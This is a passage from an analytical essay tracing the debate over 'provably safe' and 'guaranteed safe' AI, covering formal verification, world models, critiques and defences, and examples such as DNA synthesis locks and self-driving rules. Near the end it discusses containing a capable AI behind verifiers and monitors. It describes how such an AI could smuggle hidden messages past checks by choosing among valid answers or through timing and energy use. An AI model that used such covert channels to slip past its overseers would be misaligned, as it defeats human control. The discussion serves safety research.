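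The edit also doesn't address the sharpest criticism of the world model from that period. In a forum discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, one commenter thought a readable world model as capable as the AI was "very likely to be totally unworkable", even with vast amounts of AI labour. He already assumed the model would allow for Knightian uncertainty, but thought this would not help much. He gave the example of computer code. If the world model can't distinguish a safe program from one with a hidden security flaw, a cautious verifier has to block both, and nobody can run any code. A wider range of uncertainty makes that problem worse, since only better prediction would let the safe program through.

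The rest of the abstract did not change. In July the co-authors still argued for "the necessity of this approach to AI safety" and "the inadequacy of the main alternative approaches". Authors revising under pressure from critics would probably have changed those two phrases first.

### Who kept "provable"

Three months after the joint paper, two of its co-authors, Goldhaber and Omohundro, published *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (10 August 2024), a post that kept the old name. It describes guaranteed safe AI as a "broader concept" that includes provably safe AI "and other related strategies". This is the nearest thing to a first-hand account of how the names relate, and it describes a difference in scope without presenting the old name as a mistake.

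They had not lowered their ambitions for proof either. The post calls for infrastructure "invulnerable to AI attacks" and lists 14 projects, including translating between formal languages, codifying mechanical engineering so that engineers can prove things about their designs, and building small networks with verified security from the hardware up.

In the discussion under the post, Omohundro was more careful about what the word covers. He wrote that any formal security claim "will always be relative to a specified class of attackers". For programs that involve chance, he accepted that a full guarantee is often impossible and that the most one can prove is a bound on the probability of failure. For other programs, he proposed proving that a system's behaviour stays inside an enclosure that contains everything it could do. Such an enclosure is sound, but it can be far too loose. His example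 was the function x − x, where x lies between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but the simplest form of interval arithmetic treats the two x's as independent and returns the range from −1 to 1.

A commenter replied that for a large language model such ranges would grow too wide to be informative. Omohundro conceded that bounding complex networks might not be fruitful. He would instead require the AI to provide a simpler program with a proof, and he said an AI that couldn't do this had "no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". The commenter thought this requirement was almost certain to make such systems hopelessly uncompetitive.

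One of the 14 projects is a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked. The AI researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds called it "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet that it would fail. A co-author of the joint paper, evidently Goldhaber, staked $1,000 against his $10,000. Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if nobody has produced a formally verified design and made at least three copies of the lock. He loses if such locks exist and experts have made credible attempts to pick them and failed by the end of 2027. Another commenter illustrated the specification gap by asking whether a key-shaped device with pressure sensors and adjustable cuts would count as a pick. Some months later, Goldhaber put his own chances of winning below 10% because no relevant project had started.

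Tegmark used the old name even longer, giving another talk called "Provably Safe AI" on 30 November 2025, this time about having AI write verified software. So the two people most closely associated with "provably safe" both kept using it after signing a paper with a different name.

### Criticism, wider scope or merger

Tegmark and Omohundro used the joint name for the joint work and kept their own name for their own part of it. One would expect this if the change came from a merger. If criticism of "provable" had caused it, one would expect the people who had used the word most to drop it.

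The paper gives more direct evidence of a merger. Dalrymple and colleagues name seven research agendas as central examples of guaranteed safe AI, each from one or more of the co-authors. Only two have "provably" in their names: Tegmark and Omohundro's "Provably Safe" and Russell's "Provably Beneficial AI". The others include "Verified AI", "Trustworthy AI", "Safeguarded AI" and "Cautious Scientist AI". Naming the whole family "provably safe", after one of its members, would have been awkward, and inaccurate for Bengio's work, because his method may produce only an estimate that improves with computation.

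The wider scope was therefore mostly a consequence of the merger. Tegmark and Omohundro had already allowed for proven limits on probability in 2023, so the joint definition needed only a small extension to include those. It needed a larger one to include estimates and machine-learned world models, both of which came from the other programmes. The group also may not have shared a single motive. A later defence of the paper, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, states that it does not represent the views of everyone who co-wrote the paper.

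The best-known written critique, by Andrew Dickson, appeared in August 2024, too late to have caused the new name, but De Millo and colleagues had made part of the same objection in 1979. Within a month of the 2023 paper, Bayesian Investor warned that the strategy depends on people demanding proof of the right safety properties, and called this "a fairly important problem", though one that most other approaches share. Dalrymple wrote that people commonly considered quantitative guarantees "either impossible or impracticable", and he organised his programme around answering them. Seshia, another co-author, had doubted in 2016 that anyone could list all the variables a model of city traffic needs. The group knew the objection when it chose the name, and some members may have had it in mind.

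Hatfield-Dodds wrote under Goldhaber and Omohundro's post that he had been invited to co-author the joint paper and had declined. He supported the research as one part of a varied effort but found the paper "uncritically enthusiastic about formal verification". He did not say whether he had told the authors this before publication. A wish to satisfy critics like him is unlikely to explain the choice of "guaranteed". He objected to that word at least as much as to the old one, since he did not believe that any of the proposed approaches "actually guarantee safety".

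A later change of wording, at ARIA, looks more like a retreat. Version 1.1 of Dalrymple's programme thesis exists in two texts. He changed the subtitle from "constructing guaranteed safety" in the earlier text to "Constructing safety by design" in the later one, which refers to the levels in the joint paper. He had promised to channel an AI's potential "not only responsibly, but legibly and verifiably so", but in the later text he kept only "responsibly". A caption describes the gatekeeper as a workflow "to produce safe AI systems" in the earlier text and "for safe deployments of AI" in the later one. He promised "quantitative safety guarantees" in both. Dalrymple listed and explained the substantive changes to the programme, including his decision to accept estimates with only asymptotic guarantees, but he did not mention the new subtitle.

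## Critics in 2024: proofs about models and claims about the world

The new name did not settle whether anybody could provide the guarantees. In August 2024, three months after Dalrymple and colleagues introduced it, Andrew Dickson published a long critique of their proposal and of the earlier one by Tegmark and Omohundro on the LessWrong forum. He valued formal verification as a way to find faults in code. But he didn't expect it to produce strong guarantees in the near term against the AI threats that worry people most, and he gave five reasons:

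1. Proofs apply to symbols, and nobody has a complete set of symbolic rules for the physical world.
2. The most serious threats are too complex to model.
3. Even a perfect model would need data about starting conditions that nobody can collect.
4. AI will help with modelling too late to matter.
5. A proof about a physical device is worth little unless somebody keeps inspecting the device.

Omohundro replied at length in the comments. He agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions, because he expected both attackers and proof tools to become much more powerful within a decade.

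### What the engineers proved about the Mars lander

Dickson's main example of the gap between symbols and the world was the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory had used a program called PropCheck on the digital design of a system that helped it land. PropCheck examined every state that permitted inputs could produce, including rare states that a simulation might never reach because it follows one run at a time. The title of an article about this work claims that formal verification "ensures" a safe landing.

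The engineers had proved only that the design was free of internal faults. They had proved nothing about the descent itself, and a defective transistor could still have stopped the computer. Dickson added that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to programming and software. Even perfect verification would remove only that 20%, so about 40 of every 100 missions would still fail.

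These figures are rough, because there have been only a few dozen missions and engineers learned from the early failures. Even the 20% overstates what verification could prevent, since software failures include programs that correctly follow a mistaken specification. The case is good evidence of what a proof about a spacecraft normally covers, but weaker evidence that nobody could prove more, because the engineers did not try to model the rest of the mission.

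Dickson also argued that if proofs that a drone cannot crash were remotely practical, somebody would already be selling them, because they would be worth a great deal of money. He knew of no formal guarantee of this kind for any engineered system. One commenter offered as a counterexample ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft that Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and others formally verified in 2015. Another commenter read their paper and found that the proof covers only part of the problem and assumes that the aircraft respond correctly to instructions and have no mechanical faults. So people can prove useful things about moving aircraft and not only about code, but this proof is conditional in the way one would expect from Dickson's first reason.

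### Known physics and five million bridges

Omohundro disputed the claim that physics lacks a complete set of rules. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity account for everything in ordinary human experience. Carroll's claim covers energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, while a chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts. Engineers in each field build simpler models on top of these theories.

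A commenter objected that almost nobody can calculate everyday events from the basic equations. Someone who knew only quantum field theory, and had never seen water freeze, could not work out how it freezes under pressure. Scientists instead find approximations that suit each problem and check them by experiment. Another commenter defended Omohundro's claims about physics, arguing that an unlimited computer could calculate the right freezing point from the known equations, but added that he probably agreed with the critic about formal verification. It seems right to treat these as separate questions. The laws may be complete, but a proof about a device also requires deriving the device's behavior from those laws, and in most cases nobody has done that.

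Omohundro's better reply was that a proof often doesn't require a detailed prediction. He gave the example of a weight on a spring, which obeys the equation

m·d²x/dt² = −kx,

where *m* is the mass, *x* the distance from the rest position and *k* the stiffness. The total energy E = ½mv² + ½kx², where *v* is the speed, stays constant. Neither term can be negative, so ½kx² can never exceed E, and the weight can never be further than √(2E/k) from its rest position. With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and an energy of 1 joule, the limit is 10 centimetres. It holds for all time, and nobody has to simulate anything.

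Friction only removes energy, so the limit still holds. But anyone who pushes the weight adds energy and can break the limit, which is a problem for a method meant to stop attackers. A commenter also doubted that a system built from neural networks obeys any law this simple. Omohundro agreed that intelligent behaviour would be hard to predict in detail, but said he wanted only to prove that it stays within constraints.

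Omohundro also conceded that physicists rely on some assumptions that nobody has derived from the basic laws, such as the assumption that the speeds of gas molecules are unrelated before they collide. He would add these assumptions to the axioms, which he called "risky in an adversarial context". A theorem proved this way is true of the world only if the added axioms are true.

Dickson had concluded that people could at best obtain guarantees about rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods. Omohundro replied that the world has about five million bridges, many of which have stood for centuries, and that engineers have written down the rules for building them. He argued that if people translated those rules into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, an AI that designed a bridge could also supply a proof that its design followed them.

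One commenter answered that the rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse could obey every rule and exploit whatever the rules leave out. The certificate would prove only that the design complies with the rules. The evidence that compliant bridges stay up comes from bridges whose designers meant well. Omohundro accepted that today's engineering practice would probably not withstand a powerful adversary, but he still saw a large benefit in certificates because a buyer would no longer have to trust an expert who might be incompetent or corrupt. Certificates would catch an expert who skipped a rule. But Tegmark and Omohundro had based their case for proof on intelligent and hostile opponents, who would follow the rules and look for gaps in them.

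### Designing systems so that people can verify them

Dickson's objection about complexity was that the worst AI threats all involve people. Suppose developers want to prove that a chatbot never helps spread misinformation. Somebody might post its answer online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so the developers would not know whose minds to model. They would also struggle to write the specification, because a genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context.

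Instead of proposing to model all this, Omohundro wrote that people should be extremely conservative where they cannot tell what is safe, and that whoever builds a system should have to demonstrate that it is safe. He also wanted engineers to design systems so that they can be verified. Engineers need to verify only the programs they have designed for verification, so this approach is not ruled out by the halting problem, a close relative of Rice's theorem that sceptics often cite.

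Chip design provides some support for this. According to one commenter, a team reported in 2023 that it had split the problem of dividing high-precision numbers into parts a verifier could handle, and that the proof then took seven and a half hours of computing. Companies still rely on simulation for complete chips. Omohundro replied that a chip's designers must already have reasons for believing it works, and that AI could turn those reasons into a formal proof. Another commenter added that a proof only has to be found once.

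A commenter who favoured proof-carrying code raised a harder objection. He could imagine proving that a program always does what its author wants, but he could not see how to prove that it never harms something else. Suppose a database server somewhere on the internet has an undiscovered flaw that a certain series of ordinary requests triggers. To prove that a program never sends that series, the verifier would need an exact description of every machine the program might contact, including flaws nobody has found. Designing the program carefully doesn't help, because its author did not design the server.

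Omohundro also planned to rebuild the server, describing his aim as "making sure our infrastructure is safe against AI attacks". If the server's designers prove that no series of requests can make it break its specification, it no longer matters what other programs send. This is a good answer for software, although an enormous number of machines would need replacing. It does not work for threats to the human body, because nobody can redesign the body to make it easier to verify.

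### Missing measurements and late help

Predicting what a system will do with a model requires data on the system's starting state. Dalrymple and colleagues had conceded this in the footnote about toxic molecules, and Dickson complained that they put into a footnote what is often the most difficult and expensive part of the work. He cited a map of a cubic millimetre of human brain that scientists at Google finished in 2024. This fragment, about a millionth of a brain, contained roughly 57,000 cells and 150 million connections. Its map took up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of a whole brain would take about 1.4 million. The scientists had checked only a few hundred of the cells by hand, and one of the scientists thought a complete map was unlikely in the next few decades.

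Omohundro did not answer this point directly, but his spring example is a partial answer. Calculating the 10-centimetre limit requires only the energy and the stiffness, not the weight's starting position. Ammann later defended the paper with the same idea, arguing that a model can leave a quantity unspecified and still support a sound conclusion. But the conclusion must also be useful. A rule that kept every possible patient safe, with no information about the individual, would forbid penicillin for everyone because some people are allergic to it.

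Dickson accepted that AI would help to find proofs, but he thought that modelling and specification were the real obstacles and that AI had shown little sign of removing them. He estimated that human experts had already put millions of hours into these problems. AGI would at first be like having more of these experts, so he doubted that it would make a decisive difference. He expected major help only from an AI far more capable than any human, by which time it would be too late.

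Omohundro wrote of this objection, "Yes, this is our biggest challenge, I think." He blamed a shortage of people experienced in formal methods and decades of hostility from computer scientists. He reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at a human PhD level by 2026, and he hoped that AI would also translate textbooks, manuals and scientific papers into formal language. He thought society would start replacing its insecure systems only after large AI-powered attacks, so researchers should have detailed plans ready by then.

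Most of this concerns finding proofs, which Dickson had already granted. Translating textbooks would go further, because it would give the verifier what engineers and biologists already know, but not facts that are still undiscovered, such as how an unfamiliar virus behaves in the body. Still, Dickson seems too dismissive of what huge numbers of expert-level AIs could do. A million copies could in principle put ten million hours of thought into a modelling problem in ten hours. They would still have to wait for experiments, since adding experts doesn't make cells grow faster.

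### Whether the device is the one in the proof

Dalrymple and colleagues had argued that proofs would help rivals cooperate, because each side could check a certificate without trusting the other. Dickson asked how a buyer would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. A manufacturer might have made a defective part or hidden a backdoor in the circuit board. To check, the buyer would have to take the machine apart with its full design in hand. With an online chatbot, the company could send a proof about one system and run another.

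He concluded that any such guarantee would depend on intensive, continuous inspection, which AI companies are unlikely to accept and which would itself create security risks. The case of the VIPER microprocessor supports his argument, because the manufactured chips did not match the designers' models.

Omohundro responded by proposing that each component carry a cryptographically signed record of its maker and maintenance history, with sensors to detect tampering. He argued that with such records, people could have known the history of the generators on the container ship that lost power in March 2024 and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore.

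Another commenter listed what has to go right for a ship to stay clear of a bridge. Engineers must produce a safe design, managers must not remove its safety features, builders must follow the design, the crew must follow the manuals, and nothing unforeseen must happen. Provable design helps with the engineers' part, but the commenter suspected that most failures come from the other parts. Omohundro agreed that this is the case today, but he expected robots to take over much of the physical work and thought that formal rules could then govern manufacture and maintenance too.

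A signature on a maintenance record proves only that someone with the right key approved the part. The part may still be unsound if that person or robot didn't inspect it properly. Omohundro's signed records and tamper sensors are a form of continuous inspection, so he had in effect accepted Dickson's conclusion and proposed to automate the inspection.

### Did the advocates promise a failure rate of zero?

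Dickson's most serious charge was that advocates believed proofs could "effectively guarantee failure rates of 0%" for complex AI systems in the physical world, and were mostly not talking about estimates. If this is true, the advocates were offering a guarantee that no engineer offers.

Dickson's evidence was a passage in which Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that anybody who wants to be sure that their AGI "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons" must impose those requirements and never run a version that does not provably obey them. His reading was fair, since "never" means a rate of zero and the passage adds no condition about the model. He also observed, correctly, that the two mention probability only near the end of the paper, among the research problems. But there they ask for proofs that undesirable outcomes have probabilities below a limit, so they did not always demand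 zero.

The charge does not fit Dalrymple and colleagues, whose definition accepts a bound on the probability of harm, or even an estimate of such a bound. When a commenter pointed this out, Dickson replied that the results people care about would need a certainty very close to 100% anyway, because attackers exploit any weakness. He quoted the 2024 paper's warning that an adversary may find dangerous inputs "unless you have a strong guarantee to the contrary". He also argued that a model good enough to support 50% confidence would take about as much work as one that supported nearly 100%.

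He is right that the probability has to be very low. If a machine that should refuse dangerous orders has a 1% chance of obeying each one, independently of the others, somebody who tries a hundred times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the machine fails once in a million orders, that chance falls to about 0.01%. So a useful bound can be above zero, and "very close to 100%" is a much milder criticism than "0%". Omohundro wrote in the same discussion that people can't prevent physical failures in general but can bound their probability accurately.

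The calculation assumes that failures are random. If the machine always accepts a particular dangerous order, an attacker only needs to find that order once. The bound therefore has to hold for the worst order, and an average over typical orders would be almost worthless.

Dickson's other answer is too general. In the lift example, engineers derived a bound of one in a million from the failure rates of two sensors and the assumption that they fail independently, without simulating either sensor. He may be right about a living body, since nobody has comparable figures for one. The 2024 paper's definition of guaranteed safe AI excludes its lowest level of verifier, which provides no quantitative guarantee. Dickson mistakenly thought that this level would still qualify.

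### Five versions of a safe DNA synthesis machine

The argument over DNA synthesis shows how much the promise could change while the example stayed the same. A DNA synthesis machine assembles DNA to order for research and medicine, and the danger is that somebody orders a pathogen. Each proposal has the form "the machine makes a sequence only if the sequence meets condition C", but the advocates put very different conditions in the place of C:

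| Condition for making a sequence | Proposed by | What the proof takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| It is safe for humans | Tegmark and Omohundro | A correct definition of safety, and a model of what the sequence can do to people |
| The risk of harmful uses is below a stated bound | Dalrymple and colleagues | The same, and sound limits on how likely each harmful use is |
| It is not one of certain listed pathogens | The same paper, in a passage that a commenter quoted | The list contains everything dangerous |
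| An authority has approved it | Omohundro, in his replies | The authority judges well, and nobody can steal its key or bypass the lock |
| It could not help a virus to enter a human cell, according to a cautious model | Ammann | The model misses no real way in, and a sequence that fails to get in does no harm |

In the bioterrorism scenario of their 2023 paper, Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that an AI for biochemical design would not produce designs "unless they were provably safe for humans", and that synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues set a weaker requirement, that the "risk of harmful applications remains below a conservatively specified bound". A bound allows for uncertainty about the human body, but a verifier still needs some account of how a sequence leads to harm.

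Dickson answered that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus will affect a person is to simulate the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022 researchers in Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, which he considered the limit of the science. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a year contains 26,280 20-minute periods. Even if human cells were as simple as that one and did not affect each other, simulating one body for one year would take nearly 10¹⁸ times as much computation.

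This is a strong argument against precise prediction, but a safety check can reject some harmless sequences as long as it never accepts a dangerous one. A commenter who disliked the 2023 paper's more extreme claims still accused Dickson of attacking a proposal that nobody had made, since the 2024 paper also describes machines that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens". Such a proof requires comparing sequences with a list of dangerous ones, not simulating them, and it wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

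Omohundro favored a list of allowed sequences rather than forbidden ones. In his reply to Dickson, he suggested that a machine should make a sequence only if a governing body had cryptographically signed it as safe. In early 2025 he wrote that he and Tegmark "certainly weren't proposing" an automatic way to determine which sequences are safe for humans, and that they had assumed a whitelist, which a biosafety board might draw up.

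The proof for such a machine establishes that

made(*s*) → signed(*s*)

for every sequence *s*, where the arrow means "only if". The public wants to know that made(*s*) → safe(*s*). To get from one to the other, somebody has to supply signed(*s*) → safe(*s*), and that comes from the judgement of the board. A whitelist has the advantage that the machine refuses anything unfamiliar, at the price of making every new piece of research wait for approval. The physical part is still demanding, because the lock has to withstand attackers who can take the machine apart.

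Omohundro's account of what he and Tegmark meant fits some of the 2023 paper. They listed the prevention of "rogue DNA synthesis" among the physical security requirements they wanted for hardware, which sounds like restricting synthesis machines to approved designs. But it is hard to read "provably safe for humans" as "on an approved list", especially since the phrase describes new designs produced by an AI, which no board could have approved in advance. Dickson took the phrase literally, and little in the paper suggested another reading.

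Ammann, in her defence of 2025, tried to keep more of the original ambition. She agreed that nobody can predict exactly how a virus will affect a particular person. But a virus that cannot enter human cells cannot infect anybody, so she proposed testing only for entry, with a model of the cell's surface instead of the whole body. The model would have to be a sound over-approximation, so that for every sequence

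entry in reality(*s*) → entry in the model(*s*).

If this holds and the machine rejects every sequence for which the model allows entry, nothing it makes can help a virus get into a cell. Ammann acknowledged that the test would also block some useful gene therapies. She said the wider defence system she wanted to build around the test was in various ways too hard for current capabilities.

Her test avoids Dickson's trillions of cells, but someone must still show that the model includes every way a virus can enter a cell. Only biological evidence can support that claim, so the model gap is smaller but remains. Dickson had also pointed out that a sequence can do harm in more than one way, and a test for viral entry covers only infection.

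Of the five versions, the whitelist is the closest to something engineers could build, because it requires no model of the body. Its proof also contributes the least to the judgement that a sequence is safe.

### Self-driving cars and the word "modulo"

In September 2024 another LessWrong post defended a much narrower claim. Its author did not argue that proof could make AI safe in general. He wanted to show that proofs can be useful for a physical system that operates among people, and took a self-driving car as his example. The argument combines three kinds of evidence:

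- **Software.** The car runs on a verified kernel, so certain faults, such as a deadlock in which two processes wait for each other for ever, are impossible.
- **Sensors.** Engineers measure how often the sensors fail and use ordinary reliability analysis to bound the risk.
- **Driving.** A small verified program checks every action that the neural network proposes and blocks any that break a formal set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

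The rules are meant to ensure that the car does not *cause* an accident. For example, a car approaching a pedestrian must be able to stop 50 centimetres short, even if it speeds up during its reaction time before it brakes. If the pedestrian stands still, the distance it needs to stop is

vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b,

where *v* is the speed, *ρ* the reaction time, *a* the greatest acceleration and *b* the braking rate. At 10 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared and braking at 6, this is about 15.3 metres. With the extra 50 centimetres, the checker would allow the car to be 16 metres away.

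The author at first wrote that, if all cars followed the rules, they would have accidents only when their sensors were wrong. A commenter called this an obvious falsehood, because the road may be slippery or the software may misread its layout. On ice, the car in the example might brake at only 2 metres per second squared and reach the pedestrian at about 32 kilometres an hour, even with every sensor working. The commenter was wrong to say that the rules ignore pedestrians, but he had a stronger point when he added that they assume pedestrians will behave reasonably.

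In response, the author changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump into the road, other illegal acts, and events such as lightning strikes. He thought ordinary engineering analysis could deal with slippery roads. The corrected claim is easier to defend but guarantees less, because a car that is never at fault can still be in many accidents.

Another commenter doubted that anyone can define fault clearly enough. Somebody who pours oil on the road to make a car crash is to blame, but fault is harder to assign if the oil came from an overturned lorry, or if the road is icy because the city did not salt it in time. He also noted that a document from the promoters of the rules mentions protecting car makers from "unreasonable and unwarranted liability", which gives them a reason to define fault in their own favour.

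One reader raised a practical objection as well, expecting the checker either to restrict the car so much that it could hardly drive or to allow actions that nobody could prove safe. The author replied that most of the rules concern speeds and distances, which a simple program can check, and that proving the car is not at fault does not require the most difficult rule. This answer is reasonable for a motorway but less convincing for a crowded street, where the program has to distinguish pedestrians from shadows before it can measure any distance.

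Omohundro liked the post, and warned that malicious people and AIs would probably try to exploit such systems in unfamiliar ways. He listed ten ways they might profit from taking control of self-driving cars, including staging accidents for the insurance money and blocking roads. The post's author thought that developers could build guarantees against some of these, but considered crimes unrelated to how the car drives outside the scope of vehicle safety.

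Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, made the most general objection. He wrote that "safety in an open world cannot be proved", because a proof would require a system that always detects when it has met something new, which he considered impossible. He added that people have to keep a system safe after deployment, and that budget cuts and staff turnover in the organisation that maintains it are often a bigger threat than any flaw in the design.

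Dietterich wanted researchers to continue, but suggested that they call the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" means "apart from", and measure progress by how far they shrink the assumptions. The author agreed and added the phrase to his title. Another commenter had suggested a similar term when the researchers were choosing theirs, but admitted that it "isn't very short and catchy".

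## Was the claim always conditional? The argument over the word "guaranteed"

Dietterich wanted researchers to put their assumptions into the name of the field. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the joint paper, thought some critics had misunderstood the proposal. In early 2025 she published *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, where she wrote that the approach does not promise "100% safety".

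Zac Hatfield-Dodds, one of the critics she answered, is hard to dismiss as a careless reader. He attended the workshop where the co-authors drafted the paper and turned down an offer to become one of them.

### What Hatfield-Dodds objected to

In a short talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) said he liked formal verification but had seen many papers that "substantially over-claim" (FAR AI's page dates the talk to 23 October). He maintains Hypothesis, a testing tool with about a million users. A programmer states a property, for example that sorting a list never changes its length, and the tool tries random inputs, looking for one that violates it.

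He thought that trained networks are far too large to verify. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters. Nor can one simplify the problem by assuming exact arithmetic, because computers round, and the proof would not apply to them. For example, if a machine keeps four significant digits, (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 1000, but 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 1001.

The advocates mostly agreed. Ammann replied that guaranteed safe AI involves no claims about the inside of large networks, and Omohundro wrote under her post that verifying the networks behind today's language models is unlikely to be practical. Later evidence also supports Hatfield-Dodds. In *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (October 2025), Quinn Dougherty, who edits a newsletter on guaranteed safe AI, discussed a 2024 attempt to prove how accurate some toy networks are. The computation needed for the proofs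 grew almost with the cube of the network's width, so doubling the width multiplied it by nearly eight. Dougherty considered this roughly a negative result and gave up on proving things about the network itself.

Hatfield-Dodds also objected to the combination of world model, specification and verifier. He said its designers had not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because they would still have to convince him that the world model matches the world. He would rather they listed the dangers directly and argued about each one.

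Moving a problem is worthwhile if doing so makes it easier to solve, as it did for the lift's inspector. But a DNA machine would have to prove that the DNA it makes is safe for humans, and Hatfield-Dodds thought solving that remaining problem would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

He was more favourable to using AI to write verified software, but denied that people could build such software instead of generally capable AI. He didn't expect human-readable code to match machine learning at what machine learning does best. He also argued that if developers released only AI tools with no goals of their own, somebody would soon turn one into an agent by repeatedly asking it what action to take next and carrying out its answers.

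Omohundro answered that an AI could accept formally stated problems and return solutions with proofs, and that people need nothing more from it. He didn't dispute that a tool is easy to turn into an agent, but took this as a reason to protect the world's infrastructure, especially since models small enough to run on a phone might already be able to cause harm. But someone who runs such a model at home doesn't have to ask it for proofs, so a guarantee about an AI that must supply them doesn't cover that model.

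### How Ammann defends the guarantee

Ammann concedes that the guarantees are about a model of the world and that no model is a perfect copy of it. She argues that the guarantees can still support conclusions about the world, provided the model is a sound over-approximation.

Such a model can be accurate without being exact. Her example is a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50. If the real temperature is 37, that prediction is right, whereas a prediction of 36 would be wrong. If the equipment can tolerate 60, her model is also enough to prove it safe.

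Ammann's other example is less convincing. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation. The hardest part to simulate was the bat's soft rubber striking the ball, so the engineers used a simplified model with three extra springs. It was good enough for the robot to beat most humans, but nobody has proved a limit on the model's error, as Ammann acknowledges. The model may be wrong in either direction, whereas a sound over-approximation may err only by including outcomes that can't happen. The robot loses a point when the model is wrong, so its designers could accept a good approximation without a proven limit on its error.

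Ammann next rejects the choice between absolute certainty and mere estimates. She distinguishes three grades of guarantee:

| Grade | Her example | What can still go wrong if the model is right |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that a statement is true | Two subsystems never operate at the same time | The two subsystems cannot overlap, but other things may fail |
| Proof of a sound bound | The chance that a subsystem exceeds 15°C is at most 1% | It may overheat, in up to one case in a hundred |
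| Proof that an estimate converges | A long enough computation would give a firm bound, which people currently expect to be 1% | The current figure may be much too low |

She also answers Dickson's worry that guarantees might hold only for short periods. In a design called the black-box simplex architecture, a capable but untrusted controller runs the system, and a simple, cautious one is ready to take over. The verifier only has to show that the cautious controller could still rescue the system a few steps from now.

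Suppose a cart moves towards a wall at no more than 10 metres per second, and its emergency brake can always stop it within 10 metres. Once a second, a checker works out how close the cart could get to the wall in the next two seconds. At 32 metres from the wall, the cart will still be at least 12 metres away after two seconds, so the checker lets the untrusted controller continue. A second later the cart may be at 22 metres, and after two more seconds it could be only 2 metres away, too close for the brake to stop it. The brake therefore takes over at the next step, when the cart is still at least 12 metres away. Each check covers only two seconds, but repeating it every second keeps the cart from hitting the wall for as long as the cart runs.

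This is a good answer to the worry about short periods, but it still depends on the brake. If ice reduces the braking rate from 5 to 2 metres per second squared, the cart needs 25 metres to stop and hits the wall even though every check was correct.

Ammann also repeats the joint paper's argument that every safety method rests on beliefs about the world, and that her approach makes them explicit. She contrasts it with Constitutional AI, in which a company trains a model on a written list of principles but cannot easily tell how the list affects the model's behaviour. She isn't convinced that her approach needs more assumptions than others, or more doubtful ones. That seems fair as a comparison of methods, but it is a defence of conditional guarantees, and the dispute is also about whether anyone can meet the conditions.

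### Feasible for power grids, important for general AI

Ammann concedes substantial limits to the approach's scope. She considers it best suited to fields that scientists understand well and are not dominated by chaos, such as electricity grids and supply chains. It is less suited to problems that depend on the actions of individual people, unless those actions average out over a large population. She does not consider it a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is so open that formally specifying safety "seems intractable".

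In a comment under her post, Hatfield-Dodds wrote that he remained frustrated. He said advocates describe closed, well-understood domains and leave out natural language when they argue that their approach is *feasible*, but say the world needs rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI when they argue that it is *important*. He said they also call the approach a complement to current safety practice while calling that practice irresponsible and inadequate. He added that these contrasting claims often come from different advocates.

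The part of the complaint about current practice is weaker, since a safety method can be inadequate alone and still worth keeping. The part about scope is stronger, because Dalrymple and colleagues open their abstract by saying that reliable safety matters especially for AI with "a high degree of autonomy and general intelligence", a description that doesn't fit a grid controller.

Ammann makes both arguments and connects them. She has in mind general AI that can manipulate people, copy itself out of its developers' computers or do research on its own, but cannot yet discover new physics by computation alone. This AI stays in a secure container, and people let out only the answers that a verifier has checked for a particular narrow task. Many of these narrow applications together could have a wide reach. The argument is consistent only if nothing except the checked answers gets out.

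A malicious AI could hide a message in an answer that passes every check. If 1,024 different schedules for a power grid all meet the specification, the AI can send ten bits of information to whoever reads the schedule by choosing among them. Ammann therefore proposes also requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Where this is too strict, she would accept a limit on how much information the choice can carry.

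A commenter who had done doctoral research on program synthesis doubted that this would handle an AI able to exploit human psychology. He asked how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of the human mind, and what share of economically valuable work has provably unique answers. Another commenter suggested that the missing model might be an assumption that no message shorter than *N* bits can harm a person psychologically, which would let people safely use the AI *N* times. But the AI could also send information through its response time or energy use, and nobody knows a safe value for *N*.

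Under this proposal, a thousand uses would carry up to 1,000 bits, enough for 125 characters of ordinary text. The proof that each answer carries at most one bit may be sound, but the claim that 1,000 bits are harmless would be a guess about how people would respond to them.

Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can be both feasible and informative, or that people will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. As a general statement, this goes too far, since engineers have useful conservative models of brakes and power lines, and the limit on the weight and spring in the previous section is both sound and informative. His doubt is much better founded for the human mind and body, which are also the parts of the world that matter most in the arguments for why advanced AI is dangerous.

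### Why monitor a guaranteed system?

Both the joint paper and Ammann's defence recommend a runtime monitor that switches the system to a backup when events contradict the world model. Hatfield-Dodds thought the monitor was an excellent idea, but that it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee".

He is wrong on the conditional reading. The proof establishes that the system is safe if the model is right, and the monitor checks for signs that the model is wrong. On the icy track, the monitor could compare the cart's actual braking with the 5 metres per second squared in the model. A proof can't do this because it assumes that figure, so there is good reason to include both in a system with a conditional guarantee.

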